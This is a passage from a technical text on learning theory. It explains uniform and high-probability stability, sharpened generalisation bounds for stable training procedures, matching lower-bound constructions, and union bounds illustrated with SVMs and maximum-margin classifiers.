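provided that β also limits the change in loss for samples of n − 1 examples. (Bousquet and Elisseeff use the value for n examples here. If β is proportional to 1/n, the correction is a factor of n/(n − 1).)

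The new bound is much smaller than the previous section's when δ is small. With M = 1, n = 10,000 and a stability of 1/n, the bound on the leave-one-out gap falls from 18.7 to 0.13 at δ = 10⁻⁶, and from 0.084 to 0.061 at δ = 0.05. Requiring the new bound to hold for 50 settings at once raises it from 0.061 to 0.093. However, it assumes uniform stability, which some rules, such as nearest neighbour, lack.

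The bound can also be very loose. For the earlier procedure that averages 1,000 fair coin flips, it is about 0.20 at δ = 0.05. The actual gap is exactly twice the squared distance between the sample average and 1/2. This gap is below 0.002 on about 95% of samples, so the bound is about a hundred times too large.

### Why no union bound over the examples appears

The proof uses n bounds, one for each training example. Uniform stability covers every sample, every replaced example and every test point, so the bound 2γ + M/n always holds, and there are no failure probabilities to add up over the examples, however large n is. Probability enters only at the end, when we apply Markov's inequality once to the whole sum, and δ is the failure probability of that step.

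This is only possible because the condition has no exceptions. Suppose that replacing an example usually changes the loss by at most 0.0001, but that there is one freak sample for which the change is M. Then γ = M and the bound is vacuous, even if the freak sample has a chance of one in a billion. (A later section takes up samples on which stability fails, and the union bound that they seem to call for.)

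Other theorems about functions of independent inputs allow rare large changes. Bousquet and Elisseeff also quote Steele's 1986 result that the variance of F is at most half the sum, over the n inputs, of the expected squared change in F when we replace that input. A rare large change adds little to this expectation. But to get a high-probability bound from the variance, we would again use Chebyshev's inequality, which gives a factor of 1/√δ.

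### Why regularised convex training is stable

Useful procedures do satisfy this strict condition. The best-known ones minimise a convex loss plus a penalty on the size of the model. Suppose that the prediction at an input x is ⟨w, φ(x)⟩, the sum of the features φ(x) of the input, each multiplied by a weight from the list w. Support vector machines and ridge regression have this form. The list of features may even be infinite, because training needs only the kernel k(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩, which one can often compute directly. Training picks the weights that minimise

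J(w) = (1/n) Σⱼ ℓ(w, zⱼ) + λ‖w‖²,

where ℓ(w, zⱼ) is the loss at zⱼ of the model with weights w, and λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty.

We need two constants. The loss must be convex in the prediction and Lipschitz with constant σ, which means that changing the prediction by some amount changes the loss by at most σ times that amount. The kernel must satisfy k(x, x) ≤ κ² for every input, so that the feature list φ(x) never has length greater than κ. Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that the procedure then has uniform stability

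β ≤ σ²κ²/(2λn).

The number of weights does not appear in this formula, so it holds even for infinitely many features.

The proof uses the strong convexity of J, which comes from the penalty and isn't weakened by adding convex losses. It implies that if w minimises J, then J(v) ≥ J(w) + λ‖v − w‖² for any other weights v. Let J⁻ be J without the i-th loss, let w⁻ be the minimiser of J⁻, and let d = ‖w⁻ − w‖.

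1. Strong convexity at the two minimisers gives J(w⁻) − J(w) ≥ λd² and J⁻(w) − J⁻(w⁻) ≥ λd².
2. Add these two inequalities. J and J⁻ differ only in the dropped term, so everything else cancels, leaving 2λd² ≤ (1/n)[ℓ(w⁻, zᵢ) − ℓ(w, zᵢ)].
3. The predictions of the two models at any input differ by at most κd, so their losses at any point differ by at most σκd. The right-hand side in step 2 is therefore at most σκd/n, and dividing by 2λd gives d ≤ σκ/(2λn).
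4. At any test point, the losses differ by at most σκd, which is at most σ²κ²/(2λn).

A single loss out of n has only a small effect on the objective, so if the penalty gives the objective enough curvature, the minimiser moves only slightly. Without the penalty, the objective may have a nearly flat valley, and *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that a small change in one term can then move the minimiser a long way along it. The monograph proves the corresponding result for replacement, but it uses the growth of only one of the two objectives, which makes its constant twice as large as necessary.

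J⁻ keeps the factor 1/n although it contains only n − 1 losses, so minimising it amounts to training on n − 1 examples with a very slightly stronger penalty. If we require exactly the same λ, the constant at most doubles. Replacement avoids this mismatch because both samples have n examples. In that case the same steps give γ ≤ σ²κ²/(λn), which leads to the same generalisation bound as β = σ²κ²/(2λn).

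The argument also works for penalties other than the squared length of w. For example, a procedure may learn weights for averaging the losses of many base models, using as its penalty the relative entropy, which measures how far the weights have moved from fixed starting weights. Bousquet and Elisseeff show that if the losses lie between 0 and M, then β is at most M²/(λn).

### Applying the bound to a classifier

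Bousquet and Elisseeff apply the theorem to classification by using a second loss, the clipped loss, because the theorem seems useless under the zero-one loss, where β is 0 or 1. A support vector machine outputs a real number f(x) and predicts its sign as the label y, which is 1 or −1. The product y·f(x) is positive when the prediction is right, and it is then larger the further f(x) is from zero. The clipped loss is 1 when this product is zero or negative, falls linearly to 0 as the product rises to 1, and stays at 0 beyond that.

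The clipped loss is never below the zero-one loss, so an upper bound on its expected value is also an upper bound on the classifier's error rate. It has Lipschitz constant 1, so small changes in f(x) change it only slightly. Training itself minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), which is convex and also has Lipschitz constant 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on new examples is then at most the average clipped loss on the training sample plus

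κ²/(λn) + (1 + 2κ²/λ)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

This is the general theorem with M = 1 and β = κ²/(2λn). It applies to machines without the constant offset that practitioners usually add to f(x).

The clipped loss could also fall to 0 at some other value ρ of the product. A smaller ρ lowers the training error but makes the loss steeper, and the stability becomes β/ρ. Choosing ρ after looking at the results would normally invalidate the bound. Bousquet and Elisseeff make this choice valid by applying the union bound to a sequence of ever smaller values of ρ, where the failure probability for the k-th value shrinks like 1/k². These probabilities have a finite sum even over infinitely many values. The resulting bound has an extra constant factor on the stability and an extra term that grows extremely slowly as ρ shrinks.

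In regression the loss may have no natural upper limit, so the penalty has to provide one. Suppose the labels lie between 0 and B and the loss is the absolute error. The model with all weights zero has an objective of at most B, so the trained model has λ‖w‖² ≤ B and its predictions are at most κ√(B/λ) in size. M is therefore at most B + κ√(B/λ), and a weaker penalty makes both β and M larger.

### How strong the penalty has to be

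Suppose we train a support vector machine on n = 50,000 examples with κ = 1 and use the clipped loss, so M = 1 and β = 1/(2λn). At δ = 0.05, the factor √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) is 0.00547. The table shows how the bounds depend on the strength of the penalty.

| Penalty λ | Stability β | Bound on the expected gap, 2β | Bound with probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.115 |
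| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 1.10 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 11.0 |

With λ = 0.1, a classifier with an average clipped loss of 0.05 on its training sample has an error rate of at most about 16.5% on new examples, unless the sample is among the 5% for which the bound may fail. With λ = 0.01, the bound is vacuous, although removing an example still changes no loss by more than 0.001. With this weaker penalty, it would take about 4.6 million examples to bring the gap between the bound and the average training loss back down to 0.115.

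A very strong penalty makes the gap small but the model poor. At the minimum of J, the slope of the penalty, 2λ‖w‖, has to balance the average slope of the losses, which is at most 1. With λ = 1, this forces ‖w‖ ≤ 0.5, so no output exceeds 0.5 in size and the clipped loss is at least 0.5 on every training example. The bound on the error rate is then above 51%, which is no better than guessing. Bousquet and Elisseeff concluded more generally that a stable procedure has to depart significantly from minimising the training error.

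The best compromise is usually a weak penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* balances stability against bias for convex Lipschitz losses over models of limited size. As λ grows, the stability term shrinks like 1/(λn) and the bias from the penalty grows in proportion to λ, so the best λ is of order 1/√n. With λ = 1/√n, the bound on the expected gap is 1/√n, or about 0.0045 for 50,000 examples, but the high-probability bound never falls below √(2 ln(1/δ)), which is 2.45 at δ = 0.05, however large n is.

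The cause is the term 4nβ√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), which equals β√n times 2√(2 ln(1/δ)). The expected gap is at most 2β, so this term is larger by a factor of order √n. The bound shrinks as the sample grows only if β falls faster than 1/√n. For it to shrink at the same rate as the bound for a fixed model, β has to fall about as fast as 1/n, which is why Younes calls the theorem interesting only when nβ stays bounded. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen add that the limitation matters particularly for iterative training methods, whose stability can get worse with each step.

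The factor arises because the proof allows each of the n examples to change the gap by as much as 2γ, with γ from the risk and γ from the training error. Often these two changes largely cancel. If replacing an example lowers the loss by γ at every point, the risk and the training error both fall by about γ and the gap hardly changes. The bounded-differences inequality ignores this cancellation because it uses only the largest possible change in the gap.

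Bousquet and Elisseeff noted that their bound is non-trivial only if λ is much larger than 1/√n, and that no theory guaranteed this in practice, since the right λ probably depends on the noise in the data. They thought it should be possible to improve the bound from order 1/(λ√n) to 1/√(λn), but left this as an open problem. Later proofs replaced the factor √n with logarithms of n, and *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) removed the last of these.

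## How the bound for uniformly stable training became sharp

A high-probability bound for uniformly stable training is the sum of two terms. The sampling term, of order M√(ln(1/δ)/n), applies even to a model fixed in advance, so no proof can remove it. The stability term depends on γ, and in the 2002 bounded-differences proof it is of order γ√(n ln(1/δ)), roughly √n times the bound on the expected gap.

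Four papers have since reduced the stability term to γ ln(1/δ). The last column of the table gives the stability term's value for n = 1,000,000 examples, γ = 1/√n = 0.001, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, assuming every constant factor is 1. Under the same assumptions, the sampling term is 0.0017.

| Year | Order of the stability term | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | γ√(n ln(1/δ)) | 1.73 |
| 2018 | √(Mγ ln(1/δ)) | 0.055 |
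| 2019 | γ ln n · ln(n/δ) | 0.23 |
| 2020 | γ ln n · ln(1/δ) | 0.041 |
| 2026 | γ ln(1/δ) | 0.0030 |

The example uses γ = 1/√n because, in convex learning, a penalty of the best strength gives a γ of this order. Feldman and Vondrák point out that gradient descent on smooth convex losses also has its lowest expected loss when γ is of this order. The 2002 bound is vacuous for such γ, so researchers could prove good bounds only on the expected risk of these methods, and they listed high-probability bounds as an open problem.

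### Feldman and Vondrák's two arguments

The 2018 argument considers many independent samples. If the gap exceeds some level t with probability δ, then among 1/δ samples there is a good chance that at least one has a gap above t. The expected largest gap is therefore at least of order t, so any upper bound on it also limits t.

Picking the model with the largest gap is itself a procedure that takes all the samples and returns one model. If it were stable, the exchange identity would show that the chosen model has a small expected gap. It is not stable, because changing one example can change the choice to a model with very different losses. Feldman and Vondrák therefore pick a model at random, with probability proportional to exp(θ × gap) for some number θ. Replacing one example changes a gap by at most 2γ + M/n, so it changes these probabilities only slightly if θ is not too large.

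Increasing θ makes the choice less stable, which adds about θM(γ + M/n) to the expected gap, but it also keeps the choice closer to the maximum, within about ln(1/δ)/θ. Balancing these two terms gives √(Mγ ln(1/δ)) plus the usual sampling term. The technique came from work on differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much one person's record can affect the probability of any output.

With γ = 1/√n, this stability term shrinks like n^(−1/4). The bound was the first to shrink in this case, but for convex learning it gave only an excess risk of order n^(−1/3), while the best possible order is n^(−1/2).

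In 2019 the same two researchers found a much simpler way to derive the 2018 bound. They divided the sample into blocks of n′ examples. Each block has its own gap, the population risk minus the average loss on that block, and the gap on the whole sample is the average of these. If we hold the examples outside a block fixed, training becomes a γ-stable procedure on n′ examples, and its bounded-differences bound is of order γ√n′ + M/√n′. With n = 10,000, γ = 0.01 and M = 1, this expression is 1.01 for the whole sample but 0.2 for blocks of 100. For M = 1, the best block size is 1/γ, which gives 2√γ.

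Smaller blocks would reduce the stability term further, but they would increase the sampling term M/√n′ because there are fewer losses to average. Feldman and Vondrák solved this problem by shrinking the range M. At a fixed test point, the loss is a function of the n′ examples in the block, and it rarely differs from its mean by more than about γ√n′. They subtract the mean and clamp the remainder, cutting off the rare values outside this range. The result has a range of about γ√n′ instead of M, so its sampling error on the block is only about γ. The clamping must be done carefully to preserve both the stability and the mean. They repeat both steps recursively, and the roughly ln n levels of recursion account for the factor ln n in the bound.

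The other factor, ln(n/δ), is larger than the hoped-for ln(1/δ). The recursion produces many local bounds, each with its own failure probability, and all of them must hold at once. If there are about n of them, the union bound requires each to fail with probability at most about δ/n, which turns ln(1/δ) into ln(n/δ). This adds only ln n because each local bound has an exponentially small tail. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the factor rises from 3.0 to 12.2. Bousquet and colleagues trace a superfluous logarithm to the clamping as well.

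For convex learning with a penalty of strength ln n/√n, the 2019 bound implies an excess risk of order ln(n/δ)/√n with probability at least 1 − δ. This proved a conjecture of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. Still, the logarithms make the bound much larger at realistic sample sizes, as the table shows. If all the constants were 1, the 2019 term would be smaller than the 2018 one only beyond about 17 billion examples.

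### Moments instead of failure probabilities

The next improvement came from Bousquet and colleagues, whose proof is much shorter. It rewrites the gap as a sum in which each model is tested on an example it has not seen. For each i, let

gᵢ = E[R(S⁽ⁱ⁾) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), zᵢ)],

where the expected value is over the fresh example zᵢ′ only. This is much like a leave-one-out test, except that a fresh example fills the empty place. The gᵢ have three useful properties:

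- Their average differs from the generalisation gap by at most 2γ, because putting zᵢ back into the training sample changes the risk and the loss at zᵢ by at most γ each.
- If the other n − 1 examples are fixed, gᵢ has mean zero over the draw of zᵢ.
- Replacing any other example zⱼ changes gᵢ by at most 2γ.

The gᵢ are therefore nearly uncorrelated. Because of the zero means, E[gᵢgⱼ] does not change if we subtract from gᵢ its value after replacing zⱼ, and from gⱼ its value after replacing zᵢ. Each of these differences is at most 2γ in size, so E[gᵢgⱼ] is at most 4γ². Summing all the products shows that the mean square of the gap is of order γ² + M²/n, a result that Feldman and Vondrák had already obtained in 2018. This bound has no factor √n. The 2002 proof gives one because it does not take correlations into account. Bousquet and colleagues remark that the 2002 proof would give the same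 bound even if the parts of the gᵢ that depend on the other examples were all copies of one random variable.

Chebyshev's inequality would turn the mean square into a bound with 1/√δ, so a small failure probability calls for higher moments. Write ‖X‖ₚ for (E|X|ᵖ)^(1/p). Markov's inequality, applied to |X|ᵖ, gives

P[|X| ≥ e‖X‖ₚ] ≤ e⁻ᵖ.

Setting p = ln(1/δ) makes the right-hand side equal to δ. The resulting bound contains ln(1/δ) if ‖X‖ₚ grows in proportion to p, and √ln(1/δ) if it grows like √p.

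To bound the p-th moment of Σgᵢ, the proof averages out the other examples in stages. Suppose n = 8. Starting from g₁, first average over z₂, then also over z₃ and z₄, and then over z₅ to z₈ as well, which leaves a function of z₁ alone. For other values of i, the stages follow the same nested partition of the sample into pairs, fours and eights. For general n there are about log₂n stages. At the stage that starts from blocks of m examples, the argument runs as follows:

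1. The change in gᵢ comes from averaging over m more examples. Each of them can move gᵢ by at most 2γ, so by the bounded-differences inequality the change has a p-th moment of order γ√(pm).
2. If we fix the examples outside a block, the changes for the m examples inside it are independent and have mean zero. Their sum is therefore larger than a single change only by a factor of order √(pm), which makes it of order pγm.
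3. There are n/m blocks, and adding up their contributions gives pγn. The block size m has cancelled, so every stage costs the same.

Together, the stages contribute about pγn·log₂n. The functions left at the end each depend on one example, so they are independent, and their sum is of order M√(pn). Dividing by n and setting p = ln(1/δ) gives the stability term γ ln n · ln(1/δ) and the usual sampling term.

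The proof adds up contributions with the triangle inequality, ‖X + Y‖ₚ ≤ ‖X‖ₚ + ‖Y‖ₚ, which holds however X and Y depend on each other. As in the bounded-differences proof, it applies Markov's inequality only once, to the total. The contributions therefore have no separate failure probabilities to combine with a union bound, which is why the bound now has ln(1/δ) instead of ln(n/δ).

### Removing the last logarithm

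The remaining factor of ln n comes from the number of stages in the proof. The proof adds the stages' contributions, which allows for all of them being at their worst on the same samples. Since the mean square of the gap involves no ln n, Bousquet and colleagues hoped that the factor could be removed from the higher moments too, but they left the question open. In August 2026 Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen showed that it can, with a proof that treats all the interactions between examples at once.

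The proof first splits gᵢ into its average given zᵢ alone and a remainder hᵢ. The averages are independent and produce the sampling term. The remainder is doubly centred, meaning that it has mean zero over the draw of zᵢ when the other examples are fixed, and over the draw of the other examples when zᵢ is fixed.

They then solve a special case in which each example is a fair coin flip, εᵢ = 1 or −1, so a sample is a corner of an n-dimensional cube. Double centring then gives hᵢ = εᵢqᵢ, where qᵢ depends only on the other flips and has mean zero. To control every moment of F = Σhᵢ, it is enough to find a t of order 1/(nγ) for which E[exp(t|F|)] stays below a fixed constant. After some elementary inequalities, the main task is to bound the expected product of the n factors 1 + εᵢaᵢ, where aᵢ is 2tqᵢ or −2tqᵢ.

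Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen interpret this product using a random map from the cube to itself. For each i, they draw a number uᵢ uniformly between −1 and 1. The map sends a corner x to the corner whose i-th coordinate is 1 if uᵢ ≤ aᵢ(x), and −1 otherwise. The probability that it leaves x fixed is the product of the n factors (1 + xᵢaᵢ(x))/2. Adding these probabilities over all 2ⁿ corners gives the expected number of fixed points, which equals the expected product that we want to bound.

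If every aᵢ were zero, the map would send every corner to the same random corner, so it would have exactly one fixed point. Here the aᵢ are small and vary little, so the map is nearly constant and extra fixed points are rare. Suppose x is a fixed point and y differs from x in s coordinates. For y to be fixed too, uᵢ must lie between aᵢ(x) and aᵢ(y) for each of those coordinates. Each interval has length at most cs/n for a small constant c, so the probability of this is at most (cs/n)ˢ. There are at most (en/s)ˢ such corners y, and the product of the two bounds is (ec)ˢ, which does not depend on n. For small enough t, the sum over s is finite. With the constants in the paper, the expected number of fixed points is below 6.5 in every dimension.

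Real examples are not coin flips, so the last part of the proof carries the result over. Draw a second independent sample, and for each position toss a coin to decide which of the two examples to use. Once both samples are fixed, only the coins are random, and the problem is back on the cube. For a particular pair of samples, one of the two centring conditions may be slightly off. Correcting this adds another term of order pγ, and the final result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

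|R(S) − R̂(S)| ≤ e[33γ ln(e²/δ) + M√(2 ln(e²/δ)/n)].

This bound implies the 2018 bound, up to constants, because the gap cannot exceed M and the smaller of γ ln(1/δ) and M is at most √(Mγ ln(1/δ)).

### Why uniform stability cannot give more

Liu and Lu showed in 2020 that terms of order γ and M/√n are both necessary. They constructed uniformly stable procedures with bounded losses whose generalisation gap is of order γ + M/√n with some constant probability. Their result left open whether γ must be multiplied by ln(1/δ) when δ is small.

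Bousquet and colleagues came close with an example that uses n random signs with sum T. They built functions gᵢ that have all the properties their theorem requires and whose sum contains the term γ(T² − n). With probability at least δ, T exceeds a constant times √(n ln(1/δ)), and the sum of the gᵢ divided by n is then of order γ ln(1/δ). But a single gᵢ can be as large as γn, which is √n when γ = 1/√n, so the functions need not come from any training procedure whose loss is at most M.

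*The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (Dewasurendra, 2026) explains why clipping the loss at M does not repair the example. If a model's loss responds in proportion to γT, it has to be clipped once γ√(n ln(1/δ)) reaches M. This is exactly where γ ln(1/δ) starts to exceed the sampling term, so clipping removes the part of the tail that the example needs.

Dewasurendra solved the problem with a learner that uses a very large number of meaningless features, each 1 or −1 with equal probability. For n = 4,096 training examples, one group has about 5 × 10⁴⁴ features. The probability that a given feature is 1 in at least 2,560 of the examples is about 2 × 10⁻⁵⁸, so the probability that this happens for some feature in the group is about 10⁻¹³. The probability of such a coincidence can therefore be set by choosing the number of features in the group.

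The learner responds only to such coincidences. For this group, the response to a feature is zero up to 2,556 positive examples, then rises by γ for each additional one, to a maximum of 4γ at 2,560. Replacing one training example changes every count by at most one and every response by at most γ, however many features there are. The loss depends only on the largest response with a positive sign and the largest with a negative sign, so it stays between 0 and M.

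On the rare samples in which one feature reaches 2,560, the model's loss is lower where that feature is positive and higher where it is negative. The feature is positive in at least 62.5% of the training examples in these samples, compared with half of new examples, so the training error falls while the population risk stays at exactly M/2. Other groups have limits of γ, 16γ, 64γ and so on, as far as n and M/γ allow, and those with higher limits respond to rarer events. The response grows in proportion to ln(1/δ), where δ is the probability of the event. A separate mechanism that memorises training examples produces a gap of order γ on most samples, and an independent random sign adds the ordinary sampling error.

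For all large enough n, the resulting procedure is γ-stable, and its gap is at least a constant times

min{M, γ ln(1/δ) + M√(ln(1/δ)/n)}

with probability at least δ. This holds for all δ between e^(−cn) and 1/e, where c is a fixed constant, and the same learner works for all of them. In November 2026 Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen built a similar learner that works for every n and every δ up to 1/e, with a constant of 1/256. Its features are only independent in pairs, so that it needs at most 2ⁿ possible inputs.

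The upper bound of August 2026 therefore has the best possible order for a theorem that assumes only uniform stability and a bounded loss. Nobody would use the learners in these proofs in practice, and Dewasurendra does not claim that practical methods behave this badly. A better guarantee may well exist for a particular method, but its proof must use another property of the method, such as the curvature of its objective or its randomness.

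### What the constants amount to

A bound of sharp order may still not be useful at a given sample size, so the next table compares explicit versions of the bounds at δ = 0.05 and M = 1. The 2002 bound is applied in each direction with failure probability 0.025, because the 2026 bounds limit the gap in both directions. The 2020 row comes from converting the moment bound of Bousquet and colleagues into a high-probability bound by the same method as the August 2026 paper.

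| Bound | Sample size at which it falls below 1, if γ = 1/√n | Value for γ = 1/n and n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Never (it stays near 2.7) | 0.041 |
| 2020 | About 167 million | 0.89 |
| August 2026 | About 209,000 | 0.13 |
| November 2026 | About 178,000 | 0.066 |

Removing the factor ln n cuts the required sample from 167 million examples to 209,000. But every bound in the table is still vacuous for a model trained on 50,000 examples with γ = 1/√n. For very stable procedures, with γ = 1/n, the 2002 bound is still the best of the four at 10,000 examples. The stability term of the August bound is smaller than that of the 2002 bound only beyond about 27,000 examples, whatever γ is.

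Some of the August figures are slightly higher than necessary. The e² inside the logarithm makes the formula valid for every δ, but the proof works without it when δ is below about 0.135. Without the e², the bound falls below 1 at about 76,000 examples and is 0.093 in the last column, still more than twice the 2002 value.

The constants may still be far from the best possible. The August bound has a coefficient of about 90 on γ ln(1/δ), while the learner of November 2026 shows only that the coefficient cannot be below 1/256, which is about 23,000 times smaller. Dewasurendra's proof guarantees only about 0.0015·γ ln(1/δ) from the rare features, which exceeds γ only when δ is below about e⁻⁶⁸⁰. The lower bounds therefore establish how the gap grows as δ becomes extremely small, but they do not rule out a far better bound at δ = 0.05.

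The November bound also improves the sampling term by replacing M² with the variance of the trained model's loss on new examples, though it adds a term of order M ln(1/δ)/n. The variance is at most R(S)(M − R(S)), so it is small for an accurate model. With M = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the main part of the sampling term is 0.022 in the worst case and 0.0045 if the population risk is 0.01.

### Faster rates under curvature

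When γ is small, the sampling term, normally of order 1/√n, limits how tight bounds on the generalisation gap can be. Excess risk can shrink faster because it compares the trained model with the best one, f*, on the same distribution. If the two models have similar losses at most points, much of the sampling error cancels.

The generalised Bernstein condition requires the variance of the difference between the two models' losses to be at most B times the excess risk x, for some constant B. The sampling error of the difference is then of order √(Bx ln(1/δ)/n). If this is the main source of error, x is at most of that order too, and solving for x gives a bound of order B ln(1/δ)/n. Curvature is one reason the condition can hold, since it forces any model with nearly the lowest risk to lie close to f*.

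Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy combined this condition with stability in 2021. Suppose that the loss is Lipschitz in the weights with constant G and strongly convex with constant μ, which means that it curves upwards by at least that amount in every direction. They proved that the model with the lowest training error then has an excess risk of order

G² ln n · ln(1/δ)/(μn)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Earlier, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had bounded the expected excess risk by order G²/(μn), and Markov's inequality turned this into G²/(μnδ). At δ = 10⁻⁶ and n = 10,000, the new result replaced a factor of a million by one of about 127.

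In November 2026 Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removed the ln n here too, which reduces the factor of 127 to about 14, ignoring constants. Their explicit bound for a model that exactly minimises the training error is 1310·G² ln(e²/δ)/(μn). With G = μ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.0065 for a million examples and falls below 1/√n only after about 43 million. The result extends beyond strongly convex losses to those whose training error grows at least quadratically with the distance from its set of minimisers. There may be many minimisers, and the rule for choosing among them need not be stable.

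They also obtained a rate of 1/n² in a narrower setting, where a small gradient of the population risk guarantees a small excess risk. This rate requires that the gradients at individual examples vary very little near the optimum, that replacing an example changes these gradients by at most order 1/n, and that training reduces the gradient of the training error to order 1/n. The first requirement is essential because, if this variation stays fixed as n grows, the excess risk can remain of order 1/n even for strongly convex problems that training solves exactly.

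### Unequal sensitivities

So far a single number γ has covered all n positions in the sample. Suppose instead that replacing the j-th example changes the loss at any test point by at most γⱼ. Fan and Lei showed in 2024 that the root mean square

γ_rms = √((γ₁² + … + γₙ²)/n)

can take the place of the largest γⱼ, though their bound still had the factor ln n. They asked whether it could go, and the November 2026 bound has γ_rms ln(1/δ) without it. If 100 of 10,000 positions have γⱼ = 0.1 and the rest have 0.001, the largest value is 0.1 but γ_rms is only about 0.01.

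To get this result, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen replaced the argument about fixed points with one that handles all pairs of examples together and weights each pair in proportion to the square of its sensitivity. The new proof also works for vector quantities, such as gradients, with constants that do not depend on the dimension.

There is a gain only if the training procedure treats positions differently, for instance by giving some data sources more weight. If the procedure ignores the order of the examples, all the γⱼ are equal and γ_rms equals γ. Each γⱼ, like γ, is still a worst case over all samples, however unlikely.

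## The union bound over all training examples

The sharp bounds of the previous section apply only to procedures that are stable on every sample, and many useful procedures are not. For these procedures, one can often prove that, for each example, removing it has little effect in most samples. If a proof requires this to hold for all n examples at once, the union bound adds up the n failure probabilities, and the total can easily exceed one.

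### Why many classifiers are not uniformly stable

Under the zero-one loss, as noted in the first section, only a procedure that always returns the same classifier can have β below 1. Kutin and Niyogi point out that the same is true of γ. Replacing one example at a time can turn any sample of size n into any other, and if γ is below 1, no prediction can change at any step.

Even a procedure that picks the better of two fixed classifiers fails the test. Some pair of samples that differ in one example must lead to different choices, and the loss then changes by 1 at any input where the classifiers disagree. But suppose the two classifiers have error rates of 10% and 20%, and n = 10,000. The better one makes about 1,000 fewer mistakes on the sample. Removing an example changes this lead by at most 1, so it can change the choice only if the lead is 1 or less. By Hoeffding's inequality, this has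 probability at most about 2 × 10⁻²², so γ = 1 only because of extremely rare samples.

The problem is more serious for procedures whose trained model classifies every training example correctly, whatever the labels are. If a sample contains a picture labelled "cat" and we change that label to "dog", the model trained on the original sample classifies the picture as a cat and the model trained on the changed sample classifies it as a dog. The loss at the original example rises from 0 to 1, so γ = 1, the full range of the loss. Removing the picture from either sample leaves the same training set, and so the same leave-one-out predictor. That predictor gets at least one of the two labels wrong, while the full model trained with that label gets it right, so β = 1 as well.

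The CIFAR-10 network from the first section, which fits random labels perfectly, seems to be a procedure of this kind. The clipped loss made the theory usable for support vector machines, but it doesn't help if training pushes y·f(x) to 1 or more at every training example. Relabelling an example then changes the clipped loss at that example from 0 to 1. A support vector machine with a strong penalty avoids this problem only because it leaves some labels unfitted.

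### Stability with exceptions

A weaker condition allows a small probability of failure. A procedure has high-probability stability with parameters β and η if, for each position i,

P[|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S⁻ⁱ), z)| > β for some test point z] ≤ η,

where the probability is over the draw of the sample. Kutin and Niyogi introduced the corresponding condition for replacement, where the probability also covers the draw of the new example. The procedure that picks the better of two classifiers satisfies the removal condition with β = 0 and η of about 2 × 10⁻²².

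A stability condition that counts a change "for some test point" can still be too strict. Kutin and Niyogi give an example in which the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the true label is 1 above some threshold and −1 below it. The learner places its own threshold between the largest negative input a and the smallest positive input b. Its exact position depends on the average of all the inputs, so replacing any example moves the threshold slightly and always changes the predicted label of some test point. No η below 1 works. Yet if the inputs are uniform and n = 10,000, the interval between a and b has a length of about 0.0002, and replacing any example other than a or b moves the threshold by at most 1/10,000 of that length. The probability that a new input falls between the old and new thresholds is only about 2 × 10⁻⁸. For this reason, many proofs use the change at a single test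 point, often the removed example zᵢ itself.

In either version, η is the failure probability for one position at a time. Let N be the number of positions at which the condition fails on a given sample. The expected value of N is at most nη, and it equals nη if every position fails with probability exactly η. The union bound is Markov's inequality applied to this count:

P[N ≥ 1] ≤ E[N] ≤ nη.

Once η reaches 1/n, the right-hand side is at least 1 and the bound is vacuous, but it may still be fairly close to the true probability. If the failures were independent and η were 1/n, the probability of at least one failure would be about 63%. With independent failures, η = 10⁻⁶ and n = 10,000, both the union bound and the true probability would be very close to 0.01. The union bound greatly overestimates the true probability only when the failures tend to happen together.

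### The maximum-margin classifier

Suppose that some hyperplane separates the two classes perfectly. The maximum-margin classifier chooses weights w and an offset b that minimise ‖w‖² subject to

yⱼ(⟨w, xⱼ⟩ + b) ≥ 1 for every training example.

The support vectors are the examples for which this holds with equality, and they lie closest to the boundary. Removing any other example does not change the classifier, because that example's constraint did not affect the minimum.

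Kutin and Niyogi use this to find η for replacement with β = 0. Draw n + 1 examples, and let T be the set of support vectors of the classifier trained on all of them. Now leave out one example to get S, and leave out a different one to get the sample after replacement. If neither of the two examples is in T, both samples give the same classifier as the full set. By symmetry, each of the two is in T with probability E|T|/(n + 1), so

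η = 2E|T|/(n + 1).

With n = 10,000 and 50 support vectors on average, η is about 0.01, so replacing a given example leaves the classifier unchanged at least 99% of the time. But the union bound over all n examples is nη, or about 100, which is useless because a probability is never more than 1.

The removed example is a support vector with probability E|T|/n, where T is now the set of support vectors for the sample of size n. This gives η = 0.005 and nη = 50, the average number of support vectors.

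If the inputs have a continuous distribution, removing any support vector moves the boundary with probability 1. Every sample that contains both classes has at least two support vectors, so the probability that some removal changes the classifier is practically 1, and replacing the union bound with a tighter inequality would not give a small bound. A larger sample may not help either. With a single input feature there are always two support vectors, one on each side of the boundary, so nη = 2 for every n.

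On average, however, the exceptions do little harm. An example that is not a support vector is still classified correctly when it is left out, since the classifier stays the same. At most 50 of the 10,000 leave-one-out tests therefore fail on average, and the expected leave-one-out error is at most 0.5%. This estimate is unbiased, so the expected risk after training on 9,999 examples is also at most 0.5%. (Kutin and Niyogi note that their theorem resembles a bound of Vapnik's on the expected error of support vector machines.)

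A guarantee for each example is easy to confuse with a guarantee for all examples at once. In *Sharpening high probability generalization bounds for almost everywhere stable learning algorithms*, Wu and Nichani (2021) define their version of high-probability stability so that a single event covers every position i. They then give the maximum-margin classifier as an example, with failure probability 2E|T|/(n + 1). But Kutin and Niyogi proved that figure for one position at a time. Under Wu and Nichani's definition, the failure probability would be close to 1.

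### When one event covers every example

Sometimes the failures have a common cause, and we can bound the probability of that cause instead of adding up the probabilities of the individual failures. In the example with two fixed classifiers, removing one training example cannot change which classifier is chosen if the better one leads by more than one mistake. The probability of 2 × 10⁻²² therefore already covers all 10,000 examples and does not need to be multiplied by n.

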